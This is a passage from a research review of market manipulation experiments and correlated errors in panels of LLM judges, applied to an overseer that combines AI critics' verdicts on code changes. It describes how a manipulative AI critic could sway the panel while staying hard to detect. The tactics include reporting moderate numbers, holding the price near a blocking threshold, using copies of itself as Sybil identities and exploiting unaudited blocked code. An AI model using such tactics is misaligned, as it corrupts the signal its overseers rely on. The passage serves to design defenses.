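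When participants traded in a fixed order, the price was slower to reflect complementary clues and participants delayed their trades more, as predicted, but they did not bluff more. When anyone could trade at any time, none of the predictions held. People seem to have found it more natural to hold back what they knew than to trade against it. This is only mildly reassuring about critics trained on their total earnings, which might learn to bluff even if students do not.

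Jian and Sami also found that the fixed order gave more accurate prices, and that it made no significant difference whether participants reported probabilities or bought shares. Both results are useful to an overseer who can choose the format of a market of critics. With a fixed order, however, a manipulator knows when it has the last trade.

### A single well-funded manipulator

Deck and colleagues thought earlier experiments had given manipulators weak incentives, and designed theirs to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each started a three-minute period with 300 units of cash and a clue that was right two times out of three. The manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the cash in the market, and knew the true value of the share. Trading profits were worth nothing to the manipulator. The manipulator had also been among the better earners in an earlier session, while the traders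 were new to the game.

Separate forecasters watched the market and divided 100 units between Black and White, and a proper scoring rule determined their pay. The manipulator's pay depended entirely on how much the forecasters put on the wrong event. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be active but not when. A manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 periods.

In two comparison sessions without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price that reflected all the clues was 0.69 in one and 0.59 in the other. Traders in the latter session had 50% more cash, to check that extra money alone did not make prices inaccurate. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Forecasters with some experience of such markets did no better than chance. Novices' investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, so they would have done better to ignore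 the market.

The manipulators did not have to drive the price to the wrong extreme. They mostly kept it near the middle:

| | Average price when the share was worth 0 | Average price when it was worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| Manipulator active | 55.0 | 59.2 |

The market without a manipulator was also a poor guide to a share's value, since prices differed by only ten points between a worthless share and one worth 100. The manipulators reduced that gap to about four points. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so all 20 periods with possible manipulation come from the same eight traders. An unusually confused group could explain some of the result.

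These manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, so watching for traders who lose money would not have caught them. Trading volume was a better sign, averaging about 26 trades in periods with a manipulator and 16 in periods without one.

The open offers also contained some information that the price no longer reflected. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the bids and asks. When they were active, asks outnumbered bids by an average of 4.0 if the share was worth 0 and 1.9 if it was worth 100, and the forecasters who earned most paid attention to this balance. Because asks outnumbered bids in both cases, forecasters had to consider the size of the surplus. Deck and colleagues add that a more sophisticated manipulator might also post misleading offers. Still, an overseer who keeps each critic's individual reports can check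 the combined signal against them.

### When suspicion does the damage

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, started from a market that works well without manipulators. Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four "managers". One of three states was true, and each trader learned one of the two false states. They then had two minutes to trade three securities, each paying 10 if its state was true. The managers saw the prices of all trades and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it matched a false one, and earned 100 if they kept the status quo.

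In some periods, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They had the same cash and securities as everyone else, but they earned 1,000 if the managers chose a policy that the manipulators knew to be wrong and lost 400 if the managers chose either of the other two. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were active. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were active.

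| | No manipulators, and everyone knows | No manipulators, but people suspect them | Manipulators, and everyone knows | Manipulators, and people suspect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True security has the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes for the right policy | 88% | 71% | 53% | 47% |
| Average payoff from following the highest price | 343 | 374 | 180–230 | 130–175 |
| Average payoff from the managers' actual votes | 312 | 237 | under 100 | under 100 |

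(The ranges in the third row cover managers who follow the highest price always and those who do so only when it is well ahead.)

Suspicion alone left the prices as informative as before, but the managers used them much less. They gave up 37% of what they could have earned by always following the highest price. They voted for the status quo 13% of the time, compared with 2% when they knew the market had no manipulators.

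When manipulators were active, prices were a worse guide but still worth following. A manager who thinks the leading policy, the one with the highest price, is right with probability p expects 800p − 400 from choosing it, which beats the status quo when p is above 0.625. The leading policy was right more often than that, whether or not people knew about the manipulators. But between a fifth and a third of votes went to a different policy, and the managers earned less than they would have by always keeping the status quo. They voted against the leading policy even when its lead was clear. In periods with manipulators where the highest price was at least four times the next, the leading policy was right in 25 of 28 markets.

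These averages include some bad sessions. With manipulators active, keeping the status quo did better than following the market in five of the 14 sessions. The managers also seemed to follow prices more in the sessions where prices were reliable, so their distrust was partly justified, but much too strong.

An overseer who is worried about one of the critics could easily make the same mistake when reading the panel's estimate. A fixed rule for acting on the signal avoids it. In the sessions where only the potential manipulators knew whether they were active, always following the highest price would have earned an average of 242 across periods with and without manipulation. The distrust may be specific to markets. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which markets coped with manipulation better than group discussion, yet both participants and outside observers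 trusted the groups more.

### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is the manipulators' resources, and Deck and colleagues stress it themselves. But the share of the market they controlled does not match the results very well:

| Experiment | Who distorted the price | Did the direction depend on the truth? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Half the traders | No, always upward | No loss of accuracy found |
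| Oprea and colleagues | Some of the traders | No, toward an unrelated target | No loss of accuracy found |
| Veiga and Vorsatz, first experiment | Robot buying ten shares, when the traders held 24 | No, up and then down | Last price too high if the value was low |
| Veiga and Vorsatz, follow-up | Robot buying ten shares, when the traders held 48 | No, up and then down | Average price too high in one case, last price unaffected |
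| Deck and colleagues | One trader with a third of the cash | Yes, against the truth | Price almost unrelated to the clues |
| Choo and colleagues | Two of eight traders | Yes, toward a state they knew was false | Highest price right in 71% of markets, down from 94% |

Manipulators did no measurable harm in one experiment where they made up half the traders, but did a good deal in another where they made up a quarter. What they stood to lose seems to matter more than their share of the traders. In Choo and colleagues' markets, a manipulator started with cash and securities worth 250 and earned 1,400 more if the wrong policy was chosen than if the right one was. Deck's manipulators bore no trading losses. They also acted alone, so they could not rely on anyone else to manipulate the market.

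The third column probably matters too. In the two experiments where manipulation failed, the push did not depend on the truth, as in the 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea where a manipulator can improve accuracy. In the two where it did most harm, the manipulators knew something about the truth and gained when others got it wrong. Traders can subtract a push that always goes upward, but not one that raises the price when it should be low and lowers it when it should be high. Even a critic that always favors approval would push mostly when there is a flaw, so its push would also depend on the truth.

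Knowing that manipulators were present helped traders slightly. In Choo and colleagues' markets, the prices of the true security and the one the manipulators favoured were clearly different when everyone knew about the manipulators, but hard to tell apart when traders only suspected them. The direction of this effect is consistent with Chen and colleagues' equilibria. But in most markets, an ordinary trader who knew that two of the other seven were manipulators still could not tell whose offers to ignore.

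The robot's record was mixed partly because it bought early, which gave other traders time to respond, and the price had partly recovered by the end. An overseer facing that robot should use the last price rather than the average over the period, but the average would be safer against a manipulator who waits until the end.

It also matters whether the manipulator has to achieve a particular price or only spoil a decision. Hanson, Oprea and Porter's manipulators had to raise the median price, which takes many trades. Deck's manipulators could earn half of the maximum by making the market useless, since a forecaster who knows nothing divides the money equally. Choo and colleagues' manipulators earned 500 more if confusing prices made managers keep the status quo than if managers chose the right policy. In the code-review example, if the market opens at 0.50 and the system blocks changes at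 0.65, a manipulator can get a change approved just by stopping the price from moving. Sending uncertain cases to a person would remove that advantage.

In all these experiments, the shares paid out according to the truth, whatever the observers decided. Some markets pay only on the option that someone chooses. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers, A or B. The market puts A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%, and an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the manager hires B, the market on A is void and the expert earns nothing from trading on A. But suppose the expert raises A to 70% and pushes B down to 69%. The manager then hires A, the false trade on B costs nothing because that market is void, and the expert expects a profit on A. An overseer who audited only approved code would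 create a similar opportunity, since a critic could push the estimate above the blocking threshold and avoid any penalty because the blocked code would not be audited.

### What student markets cannot establish

The failures to find an effect are weaker evidence than they look. Veiga and Vorsatz ran only six sessions of each kind, too few for a rise in the last price from 213 to 237 to be statistically significant. A shift of that size might still matter to someone with a stake in the verdict, especially near a threshold.

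The stakes were also small and the markets short. Participants in Deck and colleagues' experiment earned about $33 a day, and no trading period exceeded five minutes in the double-auction experiments whose period lengths are known. Such markets can't show whether a distortion would last for weeks, as Rasooly and Rozzi found that distortions did in real markets. Double auctions also don't show what would happen in an LMSR, where the automated market maker always takes the other side of a manipulator's trade, or on a panel that averages its critics' reports.

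The traders were separate people with separate clues, and the experimenter made sure that their errors were independent. If a panel's critics all miss the same flaw, none of them has the information to correct a false price. Manipulators were also active in 16 of Deck's 20 periods and in 8 of the 14 periods in each of Choo and colleagues' sessions, so the other participants had good reason to watch for them and plenty of practice. If a critic lied only rarely, the rest of the panel would have less reason to watch for lies and little practice at spotting them.

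## Manipulation attempts in real prediction markets

Rasooly and Rozzi traded in real prediction markets to test how long price distortions last. They chose at random which markets to push up, push down or leave alone, so they could attribute lasting differences between the groups to their own trades.

### Random pushes in 817 markets

The experiment took place on Manifold, a website where users write most of the yes-or-no questions and later resolve them. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each of 817 markets to one of three groups with equal probability. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. They made each change with a single trade that was not based on any information.

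The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points. A full correction would have brought it to zero.

| Time after the trade | Gap in points | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The last figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where an old trade could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points. Ordinary news makes the later estimates less precise, and the 95% confidence interval at 60 days runs from about 3 to 8 points. That rules out a full recovery, but it leaves open whether prices were still recovering after the first month.

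These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders each before the push. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and markets where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's own currency, or about $2. Users could not turn this currency back into dollars, but they could donate it to charity, and the site ranked them by their earnings. Manifold's prices were still well calibrated on average, in that events priced near 40% happened about 40% of the time, but this evidently did not prevent someone from moving a price by 5 points for about $2 or less.

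### Why traders undid only part of the push

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, each trader has a private estimate of the event's probability, dislikes risk and trades with an automated market maker. When someone manipulates the price, traders who think the new price is wrong bet against it. Each will risk only a limited sum, so the price can settle before it fully returns to its earlier level.

In a simulated market of 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an outsider raised the price from 0.50 to 0.55. Randomly chosen traders then adjusted their bets one at a time. After 100 adjustments, they had undone 40% of the push on average. The average was 82% with 61 traders, who had more money between them, and 52% with 11 traders whose beliefs were all 0.50.

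A distortion can therefore last even when it fools nobody. It lasts longer if traders also learn from the price. Suppose a trader's own estimate is π and the market price is p. The model gives the trader a revised belief of

λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ is the weight that the trader puts on the price. The price then looks wrong by only (1 − λ)(p − π). A trader who started at 0.50 and sees a price of 0.55 would normally think it 5 points too high. With λ at 0.4, the trader thinks it 3 points too high and bets less against it. In the simulations with 11 traders, the share of the push undone fell from 40% to 33% when λ was 0.4 and to 16% when it was 0.8. When λ was 1, traders accepted any price and undid nothing.

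Limited funds and learning would each produce a partial recovery that slows over time, as happened on Manifold, so the average results cannot show how much each contributed.

### Which markets recovered better

One way to check whether traders learn from the price is to see whether they undo more of a push when they have another estimate to consult. About 9% of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, so traders in those markets had less need to take their estimate from Manifold's price. After a week, they had undone about twice as much of the push as traders in the other markets.

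| Feature of the market | Share undone in a week, with the feature | Without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

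Every difference has the sign the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also couldn't assign these features at random. A question that interests many people may attract both a Metaculus page and more alert traders, so the page may not have helped. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, only 37% of the push had disappeared after a week.

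Traders might have made more effort with real money at stake. Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars at roughly one to one, and Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up on 110 of them, moving each price up or down by 4 points. The trades cost $1,729. The gap between the raised and lowered markets fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six days, a recovery of about 42%. This was faster than in the main experiment, but the redeemable markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, the recovery was 43% with redeemable currency and 51% without it. Real money therefore made no clear difference, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 110.

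Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the size of each trade. They suspect that a medium-sized push to the price has the most lasting effect, because a tiny one achieves little and a huge one looks implausible and persuades nobody. They used only one size of push in each experiment, so this is still a conjecture.

### Racetrack bets that left no trace

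An earlier field experiment, *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (Camerer, 1998), found almost no lasting effect. Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses, cancelled them before the race, and matched each horse with a control horse at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money toward the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect was gone within about 20.

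The two experiments tested different things. A racetrack pools the bets on a race and sets the odds by each horse's share of the money. Cancelling a bet takes its money out of the pool, so its direct effect on the odds disappears even if nobody reacts. The bet could have had a lasting effect only if other bettors had imitated it. On Manifold, the trade stayed in place, so the price could recover only if somebody bet against it.

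Racetracks also have features that should make manipulation harder. Races repeat, so bettors probably agree more closely about what the odds should be, and agreement speeds up the correction in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations. Bettors find out who won within minutes, whereas the Manifold questions had at least a month to run.

In Camerer's published account, some bettors seem to have taken the bets as information and others not, and their reactions roughly cancelled out. In the working paper, Camerer (1996) had concluded more simply that bettors did not mistakenly infer information from the bets. If the published account is right, the odds recovered partly because bettors reacted differently from one another.

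### Attempts to move election odds

For more than a century, partisans have bet on elections to make their candidates look stronger. Rhode and Strumpf's *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) studied several such attempts in the United States and found that prices usually returned close to their earlier levels within hours or days.

Prices recovered fastest after the largest attack. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the betting site TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Within five minutes of the attack's start, the loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The price took about 45 minutes to recover from a smaller fall of 13 points in September. Neither attack changed the forecast for long, but Rhode and Strumpf hesitate to call them failures, because the October attack took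 an investment of about $20,000 and won coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

They also collected betting odds from New York newspapers for elections between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and the press often reported the stakes. They found 46 accusations of rigging, of which 19 concerned serious attempts to push the odds and the rest sham bets or bluffs. In presidential races, the odds moved by about 3.5 points on the day of an alleged attack and returned to their earlier range within two days. Newspapers could report only the attacks that somebody noticed, so a quiet push that lasted for weeks would not be among the 46. Some of the accusations may also have been false, and real news may have moved the odds instead.

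Rhode and Strumpf avoided this problem on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, where one of them made 11 planned trades on the presidential election, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. Iowa ran one market on who would win the popular vote and another on each candidate's share of it, so when a trade hit only one market, the other served as a control. On average, traders undid half of the price change within two hours and all of it within twelve. The control market barely moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the trades for news.

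Iowa's prices recovered in hours, while Manifold's had not recovered in 60 days. Differences between the markets may explain part of this contrast. The Iowa markets had about a thousand active traders, who could compare two linked prices, and covered a single race that newspapers and pollsters followed closely. Many Manifold markets had no trades on a typical day. Chance may also explain part of the contrast, because the 11 Iowa trades are too few to detect a small lasting effect.

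Most historical cases lack even this limited comparison. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, an email about a prediction market circulated on a mailing list for members of the FDP, a small liberal party. Trading in the party's contracts then increased, but so did trading in every other party's. Rasooly and Rozzi consider such cases good evidence that people try to manipulate markets, but not of whether they succeed.

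The best-documented large trader was active on Intrade, an exchange that took over $230 million in bets on the 2012 US presidential election. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses anonymous records of every transaction to show that this trader's account lost almost $7 million by betting on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama. The account supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks.

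On Election Day, this trader posted offers to buy tens of thousands of Romney contracts at 28 to 30 and to sell Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71 first had to buy everything on offer. That evening Obama's price rose on the rival exchange Betfair but stayed near 70 on Intrade, where other traders could not deposit new funds quickly enough to exhaust these offers. Holding the price for 90 minutes cost the trader over $375,000. The trader withdrew at about 9 pm, as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting. Intrade's price then jumped to Betfair's level.

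That jump is strong evidence that the orders had been holding the price down. The size of the effect over the whole campaign is harder to estimate, because Betfair's price had been 5 to 10 points higher for months and the two exchanges may have differed for other reasons. The motive is also uncertain. Someone who expected Romney to win could have bought the same bet more cheaply on Betfair, but Americans had difficulty using it. Rothschild and Sethi consider political manipulation the most plausible explanation, though they doubt it had any political effect, since people could easily see that Intrade disagreed with other markets.

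Intrade's forecasts were about as well calibrated as sophisticated poll averages, even though 87% of traders bet in only one direction. Rothschild and Sethi suggest that opposing biases partly cancelled out and that money may have passed from worse forecasters to better ones.

The October 2004 trader drove the price down by 44 points in about three minutes, and it recovered within minutes. The 2012 trader kept the price at a believable level for hours. This fits the conjecture that modest distortions last longer, but the 2012 trader also spent far more money, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to plausibility and how much to funding.

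### Moving the price that settles the bet

None of these traders could directly decide who won an election or a race, but some newer contracts settle on a number that a trader can move. On the prediction market Polymarket, for example, people can bet on whether the price of bitcoin will be at least as high in five minutes as it is now. Someone who holds this contract can trade bitcoin itself in the last few seconds and change the result.

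*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a study by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, looked for this behaviour. It compared bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, before and after the five-minute contract launched in February 2026. After the launch, net orders in the ten seconds before settlement rose by about 50%. The jump was almost four times as large when the contract was priced near even and a small push could decide it. In those close cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted.

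The study then treats the 10% of five-minute periods with the most unusual late orders as manipulated. When the late orders in these periods ran against a side that the market had given a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary periods. Manipulation may not explain all of this difference, because sudden news can also cause heavy late trading and an upset. The study identifies 821 accounts as likely manipulators because they profited in these periods, so the $8.2 million they made there over two months partly reflects how the study chose them. But they only broke even the rest of the time, which is odd for traders who were simply skilled.

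A change in Polymarket's rules provides better evidence. In August 2026, the platform began settling the contract on an average price instead of a single closing price. From 14 August, the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push confined to the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. After the change, late pushes no longer decided outcomes. The 921 accounts identified by the same method in the 79 days before it made $7.4 million in manipulated periods during that time, but only $8,000 over the next 79 days. Groups chosen for past profits tend to do worse later, but a fall by a factor of 900 is rare.

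Longer contracts also seem harder to manipulate. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same single closing price, yet late orders rose by only about 7% when it settled, with no sign of a reversal. Over a longer period, ordinary trading is more likely to move the price too far from its starting level for a late push to change the outcome.

An overseer that scores critics against one quick audit resembles Polymarket before August. Running several checks, at different times and by different methods, would reduce what a critic gains by interfering with any one of them. The overseer should also take the most care with close cases, where a little interference is enough to change the result.

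### Five critics and a visible price

A panel of five critics has fewer traders than any market in the Manifold experiment, where the minimum was ten. AI critics can trade within seconds, so the number of trades matters more than the number of days. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation with 11 traders, the first three trades after the manipulator pushed the price undid only 14.5% of the change. If three critics with similarly limited funds traded after a manipulator, most of the distortion would remain when the overseer read the price. Larger budgets would speed up the correction but would also let the manipulator move the price further.

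Learning can do as much harm when the overseer uses a mean or a median. Suppose the fifth critic in the running example reports first, and each of the four honest critics then reports a weighted average of that report (0.4) and its own estimate (0.6). Any report below about 0.56 from the fifth critic now brings the mean under the threshold of 0.65. When the critics reported separately, it had to go below 0.28. The median could not fall below 0.72 with separate reports, but it now drops under 0.65 if the fifth critic reports less than about 0.54.

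The weight of 0.4 is an assumption, and the actual weight would probably depend on the number reported. Honest critics might dismiss a report of 0.02 as a mistake but take 0.54 seriously, especially if it came with a reasonable argument. A manipulator on such a panel would therefore do better with a moderate number, which is also harder for the overseer to spot afterwards.

The simplest defence is to record each critic's estimate before it sees the price or any other critic's report. The overseer can then compare the final signal with those estimates, much as Manifold's traders could compare a price with Metaculus's forecast. This works only to the extent that the critics make different errors. Camerer's bettors seem to have protected the odds by disagreeing about what a large bet meant, and five copies of one model would be much less likely to disagree.

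## How independent AI judges are of one another

A panel can resist a manipulative member only if the other members can outvote or correct it, and they can do neither if they make the same mistake it is trying to cause. Suppose the four honest critics in the running example all overlook the flaw and put its probability at 0.30. The mean, the median and a majority vote would then all approve the change, even if the fifth critic honestly reported 0.74.

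### Counting effective votes

The *effective number of votes* measures how much information a panel loses through shared errors. Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The average of their errors then has variance

σ²·(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

For n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

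With five critics and a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, the effective number of independent critics, n, is 5/2.6, or about 1.9. Doubling the panel to ten raises n only to 2.2, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, however many critics are added. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. It describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't by itself predict how often a majority vote will be right.

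### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's May 2026 study applied this formula to nine models, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On the main dataset, MNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three such datasets. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. On a fourth test, RewardBench, the models picked the better of two answers.

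The average error correlation on MNLI was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

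Without labelled examples, an overseer can't tell which judge is best, so a panel can still be the safer choice. But even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items.

Judges might err together because some items are hard. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and estimated how often each judge made each kind of mistake in each group. Kohli then simulated judges who made mistakes independently at those rates, which gave the predictions in the last column. On MNLI the real panel fell 22 points short, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall (13.5% with ten groups instead of three).

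Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since an item that is easy for people may be hard for every model. Some of the shared errors are also debatable, because no label had the support of half the annotators on 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong. Still, the judges had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Samples of ten human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across the three language datasets.

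Better weighting hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement without using the correct answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the prediction for independent judges on any dataset. Weighting can't produce a right answer when every judge is wrong. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

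A more complex combining rule could learn which patterns of votes signal a mistake, but seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns, and the overseer needs labelled examples of each. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such pattern tables with simpler rules on four benchmarks, using several amounts of labelled data. The simpler rules had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

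### Whether more or better models help

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, most of them through their answers on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

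Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after they controlled for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

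The trend has continued with newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three votes amounted to 1.4 effective votes. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open-weight ones had 3.8 effective votes, yet its majority was right slightly less often than the majority of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%). An overseer who cares only about honest errors might reasonably prefer the three strong models, but a manipulator who sways one of them gets a third of the votes.

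Adding judges achieves little by itself. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 models on the language tasks that Kohli used. The count was 2.3 to 3.8 when they measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human answers, so the effective number of votes depends on what the panel is for. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges on a small panel with weaker but less similar ones made the errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Some of that gain could be luck, because they chose among a very large number of possible panels.

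Correlated panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops had only 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's study this difference was much smaller, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies.

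### How often one judge decides the verdict

Correlation reduces the information in a panel, but it doesn't necessarily give a manipulator more power. Suppose nine judges vote on a yes-or-no question, and eight of them are honest, independent and each right 70% of the time. The ninth decides the verdict only when the others split four to four. There are 70 ways to choose which four are right, so the probability is

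70 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁴ = 0.136.

In the other 86.4% of cases, the ninth vote changes nothing.

Judges that tend to err together usually split less often. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which everyone votes the same way. One dissenter can't change such a panel's verdict, but the panel is no more accurate than a single voter. For a case in between, suppose the honest judges all give the same answer on 39% of questions, right 70% of the time, and vote independently on the rest. Their error correlation is then 0.39, about the same as on MNLI.

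| | Independent judges | Correlated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Eight honest judges split four to four | 13.6% | 8.3% |
| Panel is wrong with nine honest judges | 9.9% | 17.7% |
| Panel is wrong if the ninth always votes for the wrong answer | 19.4% | 23.5% |

The manipulator raises the independent panel's error rate by 9.5 points and the correlated panel's by 5.8. But the correlated panel is wrong almost as often without a manipulator as the independent panel is with one.

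Kohli's real judges also had few close votes. They split five to four on 116 of the 1,000 MNLI items. A judge in the majority on such an item faced an even split among the other eight, which happened to the average judge on about 65 items, or 6.5%. (The comparison with 13.6% is rough, because MNLI has three labels.)

A shared flaw can make all nine judges wrong on the same item. On 26 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, the judges labeled the text a contradiction when the human label was different. Someone who knew of this bias could write text that exploits it, without controlling any judge. A model trained on the panel's verdicts can also learn to exploit such a bias, as the solver in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment did.

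Correlation can also make close votes more common. Suppose the eight honest judges are four copies of one model and four copies of another. Copies of the same model always agree, and the two models err independently. The average correlation is 0.43, close to the previous example. But the eight split four to four whenever the two models disagree, which happens 42% of the time, and the ninth judge then decides the outcome.

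The average correlation between judges can hide a group that is often wrong together. Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the correct labels in a test set so that judges with a similar bias toward an answer's position were wrong together more often. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though majority verdicts had become less reliable. To measure one critic's power, an overseer should count the past items on which changing that critic's vote would have changed the verdict.

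### Several copies of one model

An overseer who runs one model three times, or under three sets of instructions, may be counting a single judge three times. The copies may share an aim and act on it without communicating. In computer security, an attack in which one participant poses as many is called a Sybil attack.

A guarantee that limits the harm per participant protects less when several participants are copies of one model. A median of five reports withstands two corrupted ones. But suppose the fifth critic and the critics at 0.70 and 0.72 are copies of one model, and all three now report 0.60. The median falls to 0.60 and the change passes, though no report looks extreme. Under the mean, three copies out of five can move the result by up to three-fifths of the scale. In a market, the copies can trade with three participants' budgets.

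*Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for AI agents, acknowledges that its limit on an attacker's extra influence grows in proportion to the number of identities the attacker holds, and a new agent identity costs almost nothing. Some guarantees do hold when participants create extra identities. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) calls a betting mechanism *Sybilproof* if participants with the same report can't change their profits by creating or merging accounts. This property protects the payments, but a critic with an outside interest may care only about the verdict.

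The overseer could instead merge the copies' reports into one and apply the combining rule across models. Keeping only one copy's report would waste information, because copies of the same model often find different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. When the same model reviewed the material twice, both reviews found only 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. For two different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by the writing model. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain part of the gain.

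Adding more copies of the same model soon stops helping. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a small language model repeatedly estimated a company's revenue from one short memo, and the errors in its estimates had a correlation of 0.72. Treating 32 such estimates as independent produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 26% of the time. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) recommends using labelled examples to check whether a judge adds anything to the current panel. A second prompt for the same model family may add nothing, in which case the paper's method drops it.

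Reports alone can't show which critics copied others. Suppose a piece of code has a 50% chance of being flawed, and two critics that are each right 70% of the time both say it is flawed. The probability of a flaw is then 84.5% if they judged independently, but only 70% if one copied the other. Bara points out that no rule based only on the reports can be correct in both cases. Comparing the critics' written reasons is also unreliable. When Bara used text similarity to estimate how many separate sources were behind four reports, rewording the reasons raised the estimate by 1.4, while increasing the actual number of sources from one to four raised it by only 0.04.

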